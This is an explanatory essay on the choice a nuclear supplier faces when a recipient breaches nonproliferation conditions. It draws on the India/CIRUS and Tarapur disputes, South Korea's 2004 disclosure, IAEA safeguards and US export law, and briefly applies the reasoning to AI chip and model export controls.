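# Continuing or Suspending Cooperation with a Partner That Breaks Nonproliferation Conditions

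## The supplier's choice after a broken condition

Nuclear cooperation is trade between states in reactors, fuel, equipment and know-how for peaceful purposes, mostly making electricity. Much of this technology could also help the recipient make a bomb, so the supplier, the state or company that provides it, seldom sells it without conditions. These conditions of supply are promises the recipient makes about the technology's use, location, resale or inspection.

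When a recipient breaks one of these promises, the supplier can suspend supply or continue it. Suspension means halting deliveries and saying what the recipient must do to get them back. It punishes the breach and stops the supplier from adding to whatever the recipient is building. But the supplier may have engineers or paperwork in the recipient's plants only because it sells there, and a recipient that gets nothing more from the relationship has less reason to let anyone see inside them. If the supplier keeps selling, it can keep watching, but every other recipient will notice that the breach went unpunished.

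### Why suppliers attach conditions

Civilian and military nuclear programmes use the same materials, and they overlap most in reprocessing, which separates out the plutonium that makes up about 1 percent of used reactor fuel. *Considerations for Reprocessing of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) lists separated plutonium and enriched uranium as the two materials that can make a nuclear weapon. *Time for Nuclear Recycling?* (Pochon, 2026) adds that the few countries reprocessing for civilian purposes use a chemical method that weapons programmes first developed, so the process alone does not show why a plant's owner wants the plutonium.

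A treaty requires at least one condition. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. NPT members may supply nuclear material or specially designed equipment for peaceful purposes to any state outside these five only if the nuclear material involved is under safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) usually runs.

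The longer list of conditions came after India's 1974 nuclear test, which showed that a recipient could misuse technology supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven exporting governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and published common guidelines in 1978. The guidelines are not legally binding. According to the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), which contains the group's description of itself, each member applies them through its own legislation and makes its own decisions on export licences.

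The same paper gives a commercial motive alongside the security one. Conditions give exporting governments a defensible argument that their sales lower the risk of proliferation (the spread of nuclear weapons), which makes the trade easier to approve. An exporter that lets a recipient ignore its promises will find that argument harder to make for the next sale.

### The usual conditions

The basic condition is peaceful use. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), a supplier should export listed items only after the recipient's government has formally ruled out any use that would result in a nuclear explosive device. US conditions are stricter. US law requires a framework agreement before any significant nuclear export, and *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin 2026) lists the nine criteria the agreement must normally meet when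 the recipient is not a nuclear-weapon state. One of them excludes every military purpose, explosive or not.

Suppliers restrict retransfer because a recipient could otherwise pass the goods to someone who had made no promise about their use. The group's guidelines allow a recipient to send items on only if the new holder gives the same assurances. For the most sensitive goods (enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water plants, and material usable in weapons), the original supplier must also agree. The US agreements require American consent for any retransfer of material.

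Consent to reprocessing works in a similar way, but the American condition covers both the fuel that the United States supplied and any material that a supplied reactor produces. The recipient therefore needs permission to extract plutonium that formed after the fuel was exported. The group's guidelines are looser and call for an agreed arrangement on reprocessing "whenever appropriate and practicable".

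Finally, the recipient accepts inspection. Some safeguards cover only what the supplier provided and anything produced from it, while full-scope safeguards cover all of a state's peaceful nuclear activities, including plants it built itself. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed in 1992 to require full-scope safeguards before any new supply to states other than the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, though they exempted India from some of their guidelines in 2008. US agreements also require permanent safeguards on transferred items.

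The United States also reserves the right to take back its goods, and any plutonium made from them, if the recipient explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement. This right is legally strong but may be hard to enforce, because a government that has just tested a bomb is unlikely to cooperate with the return.

### How safeguards work

Verification means gathering evidence on whether the recipient is keeping the conditions. In nuclear trade, the IAEA does most of this. Its inspectors look for diversion, which is the movement of supplied items, or anything produced with them, to a forbidden user, place or purpose.

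The method begins with a state declaring what nuclear material it holds and where. Inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. They count and weigh items and use radiation detectors to learn what is inside sealed objects. As the IAEA explains, they also send small samples to its laboratories for a more accurate measurement that destroys the sample. Seals and cameras monitor the material between visits. If an inspector measured a container in March and finds the seal intact in September, the March figure still holds. The agency calls this "continuity of knowledge".

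The IAEA's *Safeguards explained* describes a yearly safeguards cycle. The agency collects information about a state, designs an approach for that state, carries out and evaluates inspections, and then concludes whether the state is meeting its obligations. An undated IAEA tally lists 189 states with safeguards agreements in force, 1,353 facilities and other locations, 25,600 seals, 1,414 cameras, and 2,975 verifications in the field. That averages a little over two verifications per location, so the agency relies heavily on seals and cameras between verifications.

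Safeguards detect diversion but do not physically prevent it. An inspector who finds a broken seal can only report it, so the value of safeguards depends on how governments, including the supplier, respond to the report.

The supplier also has its own sources of information. When a recipient must ask before it reprocesses or resells, the supplier learns something about its plans from each request. Some agreements go further, such as a 2010 US-Indian arrangement that provides for American officials to inspect the physical protection of two planned Indian reprocessing plants and receive information about it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, a 2006 American law also requires a detailed system of reporting and accounting for technology transferred to India. These sources are more fragile than IAEA safeguards because they depend on the trade.

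### The two arguments

One section of the U.S. Atomic Energy Act requires the United States to end nuclear exports to a recipient that the President finds to have committed certain violations, such as a material breach of its safeguards agreement or of its cooperation agreement with the United States. But the President may waive the cutoff after finding that it would be "seriously prejudicial to the achievement of U.S. nonproliferation objectives", Kerr and Nikitin report, and the waiver stands unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it within 60 days of continuous session. The legislators evidently thought that a cutoff could sometimes help the spread of nuclear weapons, though they did not specify in the waiver provision when it would.

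The case for suspension has three premises:

1. The recipient broke a condition of supply.
2. Further supply adds to what the condition exists to prevent.
3. A breach that goes unanswered weakens the condition for everyone.

The case for continuing has three of its own:

4. The supplier sees the recipient's activity only through the relationship.
5. Suspension would end that view.
6. What the supplier sees lets it prevent something worse.

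Premises 1 to 5 are factual claims, though people may dispute them. Whether a recipient broke a condition can depend on what the condition said. Whether further supply adds to a weapons programme depends on what the recipient could make or buy without it. Premise 3, a forecast of how other recipients will behave, is the hardest of the six to test, because knowing what harm leniency did would require knowing what those governments would have done had the supplier been strict.

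Premise 6 makes a factual claim that the supplier will learn of something in time and have some means of stopping it. It also makes a value judgement that what the supplier could stop is "worse" than the breach. If a supplier overlooks an unauthorised resale so that it can keep watch for a bomb programme, few people would dispute its judgement that the bomb programme is worse. The comparison is much harder when the breach is itself a step towards a bomb and access could at most prevent a faster programme or a larger arsenal.

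Premise 2 is factual, but applying it requires another value judgement. Some people hold that a government which knowingly aids a forbidden programme shares responsibility for it, and that no amount of information gained in return makes up for this. Others consider only the net effect on how many weapons exist and who holds them. The two groups can agree on every fact in the list and still disagree about what the supplier should do.

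The first argument needs premise 1 and either 2 or 3, so refuting 2 alone does not defeat it. The second needs all of 4, 5 and 6. If each of those three has an independent 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all are true is about 51 percent. The prospect of losing access is therefore not enough by itself to justify continuing. Continuing could still be the better choice, because the harm in premise 6 may be far larger than any harm a few more fuel deliveries would add.

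The two arguments conflict sharply only if premises 4 and 5 are both true. If satellites, intelligence services or another supplier's staff can provide nearly the same information, premise 4 is false and the supplier loses little by suspending cooperation. If the inspectors stay after deliveries stop, premise 5 is false and the supplier can punish the breach while continuing to monitor the partner.

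On paper, premise 5 looks false for most recipients today. A state that accepted full-scope safeguards under the NPT owes them to the IAEA regardless of who sells it fuel, and the United States requires safeguards in perpetuity, which are meant to continue after sales end. But governments do not always accept that these obligations continue once supply stops, as the dispute over American fuel for India's Tarapur power station showed. If the IAEA can no longer apply safeguards, the Nuclear Suppliers Group says that supplier and recipient should work out verification measures between themselves, and that a recipient that refuses them should let the supplier recover its goods. Both steps require the cooperation of a government that may have just broken its commitments.

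Premise 4 is a matter of degree. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2009. Since then, according to an article from Georgia Tech, outsiders have had to rely on satellite images, seismic data, and traces of gases such as xenon in the air. Those methods still reveal a good deal, but they cannot replace an unbroken record. Once the seals and cameras are gone, nobody can say with the same confidence what has happened inside the buildings. The North Korean case is good evidence of the value of access but weaker evidence for premise 5, since a recipient can expel inspectors for reasons that have little to do with a supplier's decision.

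Governments and companies that supply AI abroad now face the same choice, whether they supply chips (the specialised processors that train and run large AI models) or the models themselves. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed making access to the most advanced chips conditional on outside oversight, with data centre inspections that would, among other things, help show that nobody had diverted or smuggled the chips. How well premises 4 and 5 hold depends on the product. A chip in a foreign data centre resembles a reactor in that the supplier needs permission to inspect it. With hosted access, the model runs on computers the supplier controls, so the supplier can observe the customer's use directly but can no longer do so once it cuts the customer off. A supplier that has handed over the model weights, the file of numbers that makes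 up a trained model, may already be unable to observe the customer's use, whether or not it continues to cooperate.

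## What counts as a violation

Premise 1, that the recipient broke a condition of supply, looks like the easiest of the six to check. But a supplier that complains of a violation may mean any of these:

- The recipient did something that the agreement rules out by name. North Korea did this when it pursued uranium enrichment, since it had promised South Korea in 1992 to have no enrichment plants.
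- The two sides agree on what happened but read the promise differently.
- The promise is clear, but the supplier only suspects that the recipient broke it.
- The recipient failed to report material or work that it had to declare, whether or not the work itself was allowed.
- The recipient refused a condition that the supplier added after they had made the deal.

A recipient that refuses a new condition may have kept every promise it made. In the 1970s, India argued with Canada and the United States first over a promise, then over facts, and finally over a new condition.

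### India's promise of peaceful use

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with CIRUS, a research reactor at Trombay, near Bombay. The reactor needed heavy water to sustain its chain reaction, and the United States sold India 21 tons of it. Abraham and Ramana quote India's promise to Canada that it would use the reactor and "any products resulting from its use" for "peaceful purposes only". Those products included plutonium. India also promised the United States that it would use the heavy water for "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes".

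Neither promise mentioned explosions, and CIRUS was not under international inspection. Canada had asked for so little because it badly wanted a first foreign customer (Bratt 1998, *CANDU or CANDON'T*) and because it trusted India as a fellow member of the Commonwealth. Canadian officials later admitted that they "knew that reactor was naked". Their commercial colleagues had kept telling them that India would buy elsewhere if Canada asked for more.

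Both suppliers noticed the gap years before the test. Canadian inspectors who visited the reactor in June 1968 found data suggesting that India was heading towards a nuclear device, according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s*. In November 1970 the United States told India's Atomic Energy Commission in writing that it would not regard an explosive made with CIRUS plutonium as a peaceful use, whatever India intended it for, because the technology of peaceful nuclear explosives was indistinguishable from that of weapons. Sisco (1972) attached this statement to a State Department briefing, *SRG Meeting on Indian Nuclear Developments*.

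Canada warned India at a higher level. By early 1972, Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau and other officials had told India directly not to use Canadian plutonium for "any kind of nuclear device", according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011). India did not accept these interpretations. Its representatives had told the Americans that using nuclear explosives to build canals or reservoirs would not violate the promise.

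India exploded a device made with plutonium from CIRUS on 18 May 1974. Two hours later its foreign secretary, Kewal Singh, summoned the acting head of the US embassy and described the test as an experiment in technology for mining and earth moving. He said India remained absolutely opposed to military uses. The American replied that his government did not believe anyone could tell peaceful explosions from military ones, according to Schneider's *Telegram 6591 From the Embassy in India to the Department of State*.

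India's defence was better than it may sound today. A clause about purposes leaves room for an explosion with a civil purpose, and American officials accepted that such explosions could exist. In 1972 they had considered offering India "peaceful nuclear explosion services", but dropped the idea because India was unlikely to accept. India had also stated its disagreement before the test, and one party could not give a 1956 promise a new meaning by announcing it 14 years later. On the day of the explosion, the US embassy reviewed Indian officials' public statements about their nuclear plans, and Schneider (1974), in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, concluded, "We find no dissimulation here."

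The suppliers had the better argument about what the promise was for. Whatever India wanted from the explosion, it learned how to make a nuclear weapon work. If a recipient can satisfy the clause by declaring a civil aim, it can develop and test a bomb without breaking the clause, as long as it doesn't put the bomb to military use. Canada and the United States would have gained almost nothing from such a promise.

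India therefore breached the promise as its suppliers understood it, but the text did not settle whether that understanding was correct. Rubinoff (2002), in *Canada's Re-engagement with India*, goes further, holding that India broke no agreement with Canada. The same nuclear test would breach an explicit term under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's later wording, which names explosive devices.

### How Canada and the United States responded

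Canada immediately suspended nuclear cooperation with India and most aid other than food and fertiliser. Mitchell Sharp, the foreign minister, said trust between the two countries was gone. Even so, Rubinoff describes two years of talks about resuming cooperation. The negotiators reached an agreement and Trudeau backed it, but Sharp's successor led the opposition in cabinet, where several ministers thought India had deceived them. Canada also wanted peaceful-use promises for other Indian facilities, and India accepted an expensive delay to its second power reactor at Rajasthan rather than give them. After 1976 Canada would export only to states that accepted full-scope safeguards.

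The United States said much less. Three days after the explosion, its delegate at the Geneva disarmament talks read a short statement that opposed proliferation in general and did not accuse India of breaking a promise (reprinted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*). An interagency group then set out options ranging from "doing virtually nothing" to suspending all nuclear cooperation and possibly withholding new economic aid. In the State Department's *Paper Prepared by an Interagency Working Group*, the group warned that others would see inaction as a sign that the United States no longer took proliferation seriously.

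American officials had said in 1972 that any punishment would depend on whether a test "violated existing agreements". According to the legal annex to Sisco's briefing, the United States could charge India with a breach if the plutonium came from a US-assisted reactor, but otherwise it would have no legal basis for ending supplies it had promised.

The United States had built the Tarapur power station and had agreed to supply it with enriched uranium for 25 years. The annex identified withholding this fuel as the only nuclear measure likely to have a significant effect. Withholding it might also prompt India to stop paying the $15 million it owed for fuel and the $73 million it owed on a loan.

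After the test, the State Department avoided ruling on whether India had committed a violation. It said that India had mixed American heavy water with its own, so nobody could establish the origin of the plutonium "conclusively". *Stopping the Indian Bomb* (1987) gives good reasons to doubt this. The department admitted that CIRUS had started up with American water alone, and a reactor of this kind loses only about 0.3 percent of its heavy water a year. Even if India had replaced every loss since 1960 with its own water, more than 95 percent would still have been American in 1974, unless India had deliberately removed the American water.

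A month after the explosion, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger privately admitted to Sharp that American safeguards had been "lousy" too, since they had not stopped India from using the American heavy water, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation, 'Indian Nuclear Explosion'* (1974).

Two suppliers with similar promises and similar warnings on record reacted very differently to the same explosion. The American doubt about the facts was probably convenient, because a finding of breach would have forced a decision on Tarapur. Canada's reaction shows that a supplier can suspend cooperation without winning the legal argument. Similarly, Sisco's annex described the United States as "completely free" to end any American programme benefiting India that it had no obligation to continue. Legally, premise 1 matters most when the supplier has promised to keep supplying.

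### A condition added after the deal

Under the 1963 agreement, the United States promised to supply all the enriched uranium for the Tarapur station, and India agreed to use no other there. India accepted inspection of Tarapur but not of its whole nuclear programme.

The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 added sections 127 and 128 to the Atomic Energy Act. Section 127 sets six criteria for the exported goods, including safeguards, no use in explosives, and American consent to retransfer and reprocessing. Section 128 adds full-scope safeguards. Congress gave existing customers a grace period by applying the new requirement only to licence applications filed more than 18 months after the Act became law, and to earlier applications whose first shipment would come at least 24 months after that date. A House committee named India and South Africa as the countries the requirement would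 affect most.

India refused full-scope safeguards and argued that the Americans were the ones breaking the agreement. The Girilal Jain Archive's *Breach of an agreement*, an Indian editorial apparently from spring 1978, makes this case. It concedes that the United States had not formally broken the deal, as Prime Minister Morarji Desai had told parliament, but argues that Congress had "in effect abrogated" it by making fuel depend on a condition that India had never accepted. Basu reports that President Jimmy Carter promised every effort "consistent with American law" to keep Tarapur supplied, but India complained that American law had become the obstacle.

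India was right on the narrow question. It had not promised full-scope safeguards, so refusing them was not a violation. A change in domestic law also does not excuse a government from a treaty, since Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main codification of treaty rules, forbids a party to use its own law "as justification for its failure to perform a treaty". But passing the Act only threatened a breach. The United States would break its promise only if it withheld fuel it owed, and the Act let the president waive the new requirement.

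The American side had a fair point too. If a supplier could never tighten its terms, a bad bargain struck in 1963 would bind it for decades, even after an explosion had exposed its flaws. This is a strong reason for the original agreement to include a procedure for revising its conditions. But a recipient's refusal to accept new terms is still not a violation, and a supplier that cuts off fuel over that refusal cannot call the cutoff a punishment.

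### South Korea's unreported experiments

A state can clearly break its reporting obligations even when it is uncertain whether it did anything dangerous. In August 2004 South Korea, an NPT member with full-scope safeguards, told the IAEA about experiments it should have declared years earlier. In 2000 scientists at a state institute had used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium, a small part of it to 77 percent. In the early 1980s other scientists had separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium. The Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kilograms, roughly 8,500 times as much. The government said it had not known about or authorised the laser experiments.

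South Korea had broken its safeguards agreement, which required it to report such material. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, called the failures a matter of serious concern in his report that November, but reported no sign that the experiments had continued. The agency's Board of Governors shared his concern but did not formally find South Korea in non-compliance, which would have required a report to the UN Security Council.

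There is a sensible case for this leniency, because South Korea had come forward itself, and a government that expects to be referred to the Security Council for confessing to a few milligrams of nuclear material may decide not to confess. But South Korea came forward only after a stricter inspection agreement, the Additional Protocol, had taken effect and made discovery more likely. Small quantities are also poor evidence of harmless intent, because a laboratory can learn a technique from a very small sample. And Iran, whose own undeclared nuclear work was then before the board, could reasonably ask why it should be treated differently for the same kind of failure.

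For a supplier, South Korea is nearly the reverse of India. Premise 1 is easy to establish, but premise 2 is weak because nobody showed that further supply was feeding a weapons programme. The case for suspension would have depended almost entirely on premise 3, the effect on other recipients. The United States continued its nuclear trade with South Korea.

### What the rules tell a supplier to do

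Six sets of rules affect the response to a violation. They differ in who must decide that a violation has occurred and in how much choice that decision leaves about the response.

| Rule | Trigger | Operative words | Effect on supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act, section 127 | A US export fails one of the six criteria | The criteria "will govern exports" | The licensing commission cannot approve the export, but the president can |
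| Section 128 | The recipient lacks full-scope safeguards | "shall be applied as an export criterion" | Supply must stop unless the president waives the requirement |
| Section 129 | The president finds a nuclear explosion, a material violation of safeguards or another listed act | No listed nuclear goods "shall be exported" | Supply must stop unless the president waives the cutoff |
| IAEA Statute, Article XII.C | The board finds non-compliance | The board "shall" demand a remedy and report to the UN; it "may" direct "curtailment or suspension of assistance" | The board may order suspension if the state does not correct the problem in a reasonable time |
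| Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines | A supplier believes that a recipient has broken an understanding | Suppliers "should consult promptly" and "consider suspending" transfers | Each government decides |
| Vienna Convention, Article 60 | One party to a two-party treaty commits a "material breach" | The breach "entitles the other" to respond | The injured party may suspend or terminate the treaty |

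Only the American statute uses mandatory language about exports, and even it gives the president considerable discretion. Section 129 requires nothing until the president makes a finding, and it sets no deadline for making one. It also covers only acts after it took effect in March 1978, so India's 1974 explosion could not trigger it. The waivers in sections 128 and 129 set the same test.

Even the deadline in section 128 was disputed. In 1980 two Indian fuel applications were still pending when the grace period ran out. The State Department argued that they were exempt from the new requirement because the applicant had planned to ship before the deadline. The licensing commission's general counsel, Bickwit (1980), in *Application of Sections 127 and 128 of the Atomic Energy Act*, called this argument indefensible. He pointed out that it could one day allow South Africa to receive highly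 enriched uranium without full-scope safeguards, just because someone had filed the application in 1975. Carter still approved the Indian shipments that year.

Article XII.C starts from a report by IAEA inspectors, so it could not be used for CIRUS, which they did not inspect. The suppliers' guidelines are broader, covering explosions, violations of safeguards and broken understandings between supplier and recipient, and they list the termination of nuclear transfers among the possible responses. The guidelines still say "should", although Canada wanted them to be stricter. In April 1977 it proposed a binding text that would change "should" to "shall" and oblige suppliers to suspend cooperation in certain situations, according to *Pages 27-30 from FCO 66912* (2023), a summary from a British Foreign Office file.

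Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the highest threshold. It requires a material breach, which is either a repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty". Using a peaceful reactor's plutonium in a weapon would easily qualify, while a late report of a few milligrams might not. The convention came into force in 1980, and neither India nor the United States has joined it, but the International Court of Justice had already treated much of Article 60 as customary law.

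Article 60 also lets the injured party suspend only the treaty that the other side broke. The plan in Sisco's annex would have answered a breach of the heavy-water contract by withholding fuel owed under the separate Tarapur agreement. To justify that, the United States would have needed the law of countermeasures, which allows a proportionate response outside the broken treaty. If withholding the fuel was a material breach of the Tarapur agreement, India could claim the right under Article 60 to suspend its own promises under that agreement, including the ones that limited what it did with the plutonium.

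## Inspection rights that depend on continued supply

In practice, a supplier learns about a recipient's activity from several sources, and a cutoff affects each one differently. Premises 4 and 5 treat these sources as a single one, which the supplier has only through the relationship and would lose on suspension.

| Source of information | What it rests on | After supply stops |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that follow the material | An agreement that lasts as long as the material does | The duty continues, though the recipient can defy it |
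| Rights under the supply agreement | A treaty or contract that can expire | The recipient may say that they have lapsed |
| Supplier's staff and delivery records | The work itself | They stop |
| Intelligence | Nobody's permission | It continues, but reveals little about the inside of buildings |

Under the most durable safeguards, a state that bought fuel in 1970 must allow inspectors to check it until the fuel has been used up, diluted beyond use or lost beyond recovery. Full-scope safeguards under the NPT also do not depend on continued sales, though a government can still expel the inspectors, as North Korea did.

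Other inspection rights last only as long as the supply agreement that created them. If that agreement expires, or the recipient can argue that the supplier broke it, the recipient has legal grounds to end the inspections.

A supplier also learns about its partner's nuclear program by doing business with it. Its engineers see the plants they service, and if it ships 500 fuel rods, inspectors know to look for 500. No treaty can keep this information coming once the work stops. Intelligence services can keep collecting information after a cutoff, but they are poor at counting objects inside a building.

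Premise 5 is therefore true of staff and delivery records, but not of intelligence or of safeguards that follow the material. The hard cases are agreements that the two sides interpret differently, such as the one the United States and India argued over for more than a decade.

### The Tarapur agreements

The American company General Electric built the two reactors at Tarapur, north of Bombay, which had a combined output of about 380 megawatts. The 1963 agreement covered their fuel for thirty years from that October. It gave American personnel "full access" to the station and to any Indian plant handling its fuel, and let them take their own measurements.

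In 1971 the IAEA took over this work. *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (IAEA, 1971) shows that the United States suspended its own inspection rights over everything the new agreement covered. The IAEA promised not to share what it learned in India with any other government without India's consent, although it could give specific information to its board. By 1980, then, American fuel was helping to keep IAEA inspectors in the plant, but the United States could count on learning only part of what they found.

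The legal basis for the inspections was also weak. They would end with the 1963 agreement, and any of the three parties could end them earlier with six months' notice. Neither text kept safeguards on the used fuel after the thirty years were up.

India had also written into the 1963 agreement its reason for accepting safeguards on the equipment. The station would run only on American fuel and material produced from that fuel, so India held that the safeguards on the equipment followed from those on the fuel. The United States did not share this view but signed the agreement, so India could later point to a link between supply and inspection in the original text.

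The two sides also disagreed about reprocessing. The agreement let India reprocess Tarapur fuel in its own plants after a "joint determination" that safeguards would work there. The United States could block reprocessing by refusing to join the determination, but Indian ministers read the clause as giving India a right to reprocess. One minister told the lower house of parliament, the Lok Sabha (1982), that the agreement clearly allowed India to reprocess the fuel and that India would do so "when the time is ripe".

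### The shipments of 1980

Two Indian fuel applications were still pending when the grace period in the 1978 Act ended. Each was for just under 20 tonnes of uranium, about a year's supply. On 16 May 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the independent agency that licenses American nuclear exports, agreed with its general counsel about the deadline and declined to issue the licences.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (1980) gives another reason, which bears directly on premise 5. Section 127 of the Atomic Energy Act requires a pledge that safeguards will cover both the new export and everything sent before it. The commission could not find that the fuel met this requirement, because of "unique features" in the Indian agreement. Nine days before the order, the U.S. Department of State (1980) had told the commission that Indira Gandhi's new government pledged to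 keep its obligations "as long as the United States meets its obligations under the agreement". Commissioner Joseph Hendrie later told senators that he had found it hard to conclude that such assurances would hold over the long term.

The commission took no position on whether to export the fuel. In *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*, Carter (1980) told Congress on 19 June that he was authorising the export of all 39,718 kilograms. He wrote that withholding the fuel would set nonproliferation back, while sending it would ensure that safeguards and other American controls continued on the fuel already in India. Sending it would also, he argued, deny India grounds for claiming that the United States had broken the agreement and so released India from its duty not to reprocess.

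Carter admitted that India's refusals to accept full-scope safeguards and to rule out further explosions were of "serious concern" to him. He hoped the shipments would keep the two governments talking about both. He also said openly that he wanted the shipments to improve relations with India, since the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan six months earlier.

Carter and the commission both saw that the promise might lapse if the United States missed a delivery. The commission concluded that the promise was therefore not the assurance the law required, while Carter concluded that the United States should avoid missing a delivery.

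In a fact sheet for that week's hearings (U.S. Senate, 1980), the State Department said that after a cutoff India would "almost certainly" reprocess the used fuel and burn the plutonium at Tarapur. India might also take the station out of IAEA safeguards, the first such withdrawal anywhere, and stop recognising the American veto over other uses of the fuel, including explosions.

Commissioner Victor Gilinsky had already attacked this reasoning in an opinion attached to the commission's order. He wrote that India already held 200 tons of fuel "hostage", could separate more than a ton of plutonium from it, and had not ruled out using that plutonium in an explosive. He also saw no urgency, because he understood that India had enough fuel to run the station until the beginning of 1983 and that the new shipments would extend that to about 1985.

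At the Senate hearings Gilinsky added that if the United States had to send fuel in 1980 for fear of losing safeguards, it would have to keep sending fuel until 1993, with more to lose each year. He said the 100 bombs' worth of plutonium that worried people in 1980 would become 200. The delivery figures support his estimate, since thirteen more years of full deliveries would have added about 260 tonnes of fuel to the 200 already in India. He also doubted that a government so afraid of losing safeguards would act even after a second Indian explosion.

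Henry Rowen, a professor at Stanford University, told the senators that India's position was a form of "blackmail". He thought giving in would bring no lasting benefit, because the American rights would expire in 1993 anyway.

Gilinsky had found a real gap in the case for continuing supply, because the fear of losing inspection access is a reason to make any delivery. The case also relies heavily on what the recipient says it will do. A government that wants fuel has an incentive to say that inspections depend on fuel, whether or not it would end them.

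The administration's best argument was a modest one from Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher, who claimed that the shipments would at least preserve India's obligations for "another year or two", giving the United States time for talks. In return, India's stock of American fuel would grow by about a fifth. This trade was reasonable if the talks had some chance of success, but Senator Abraham Ribicoff pointed out that India had already broken off negotiations on full-scope safeguards.

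The senators also looked for a compromise. John Ahearne, the commission's chairman, said that India's fuel factory would need the first shipment by August 1980 if it went by air, but could wait until about September 1981 for the second. Senator John Glenn noted that the 1963 agreement barred India from holding more fuel than the station needed to run efficiently, and suggested that the United States could therefore hold back the second shipment without breaking its commitment. Ahearne agreed that India did not seem to need that shipment yet, but thought that the two governments had to judge that together.

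On 18 September the House of Representatives voted 298 to 98 to block the fuel export. Six days later the Senate voted 48 to 46 to allow it. According to a State Department editorial note, blocking the export required a majority in both chambers, so Carter won by two votes, after telephoning wavering senators from Air Force One.

### After American fuel stopped

In October 1982, India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, told the upper house of parliament that only one of the two shipments of fuel for the Tarapur plant had arrived, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982). The United States said its own law prevented it from sending more. In July, the Indian government had told the Rajya Sabha (1982) that it was running the station at reduced power to make the fuel last, and that it would decide on reprocessing "at the appropriate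 time".

This was close to the cutoff the State Department had feared, and India did not do what the department had predicted. Rao said India had warned the Americans that it would have to abrogate the agreement unless they found a way to save it. But he also said that India found parts of the agreement useful and wanted to keep them until 1993 if it could.

The solution was to change suppliers. In July 1982 the United States proposed that France deliver the fuel, with everything else in the 1963 and 1971 agreements unchanged. According to Sarkar's *Not Much beyond "Carterpuri"* (2019), Washington had found this solution by late 1979. If so, Carter already had at least the outline of an alternative when he told Congress that safeguards depended on sending American fuel.

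The French deal nearly failed over future inspections. Rao said that France did not object to Indian reprocessing but wanted some kind of safeguards to continue after 1993, which India would not accept. The two governments reached agreement in late November 1982, only hours before President François Mitterrand arrived in India, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *France, India negotiate arms and trade deals* (1982). The station ran on French fuel from 1983. The United States kept a small role by promising safety-related components that India could not find elsewhere, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Shultz pledges India parts for A-unit if it needs them* (1983) reported.

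Safeguards at Tarapur therefore continued after the United States stopped supplying fuel. This is weak evidence against premise 5, because India was either receiving fuel or bargaining for it the whole time, and a government in that position has good reason to keep allowing inspections.

A better test came in 1993, when France decided to stop deliveries in October, at the expiry of the thirty-year agreement (Down To Earth, *France stops supply of uranium*, 1993). A spokesman for India's Atomic Energy Commission said that the expiry "automatically lifts Tarapur from international safeguards" and left India free to reprocess the used fuel. An American official replied that India would still need US consent, according to a 1993 news report on the Sikh Heritage Education website.

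Rowen had foreseen this situation, and the text of the agreements supported him on inspections. But the inspections continued, with Business India (1993) reporting that inspectors visited periodically and two remote-controlled cameras filmed the fuel continuously. India and the IAEA exchanged letters in October and December to cover the period until their new agreement took effect on 1 March 1994.

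*Agreement with the Government of India for the Application of Safeguards* (IAEA, 1994) is stronger on inspection than the 1971 text it replaced. It covers all the nuclear material that was already under safeguards, along with any plutonium that later comes from it. It lasts until safeguards have ended on every item or until India and the IAEA agree to end it, so India cannot leave by giving six months' notice. India also promised that none of the material would go into any nuclear explosive device. The 1971 text had ruled out only military purposes, and India and its suppliers had argued over that kind of wording after the 1974 test.

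However, the 1994 agreement left the United States in a weaker position. The United States is not a party to it, and the agreement does not mention American consent to reprocessing. To move the fuel to a reprocessing plant, India must notify the IAEA and wait until the agency has arranged safeguards there. The agreement also covers the reactors only while they hold safeguarded material, which is close to the view India put on record in 1963.

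India seems to have left the used fuel at Tarapur, where American-origin fuel had been accumulating for nearly 40 years, according to *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* (2010). The reprocessing agreement let India reprocess the fuel, but only in two new plants, which India had not yet built when the Congressional Research Service described the arrangement. Harvey, in *The U.S.-India Reprocessing Agreement and Its Implications*, adds that both the plants and the material must stay under IAEA safeguards. Although India had claimed in 1993 that it could reprocess without anyone's permission, it accepted American terms by signing the agreement, as part of a wider deal that reopened its nuclear trade with the United States.

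The events of 1993 and 1994 are stronger evidence against premise 5 than the French rescue. In 1980 India would have had to argue that the United States had broken the agreement, but in 1993 the agreement ended. India was also losing France as its fuel supplier and could not keep deliveries coming by behaving well, yet it still accepted safeguards with no end date.

The agreement does not explain why India let inspections continue. India may have hoped to buy foreign fuel again, and it would have struggled to find a seller after ending inspections on the fuel it already had. If so, the prospect of future supply still influenced India after deliveries stopped. A supplier that suspends sales but leaves open the possibility of resuming them may therefore keep more inspection access than one that ends the relationship permanently.

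### Pakistan's Karachi reactor

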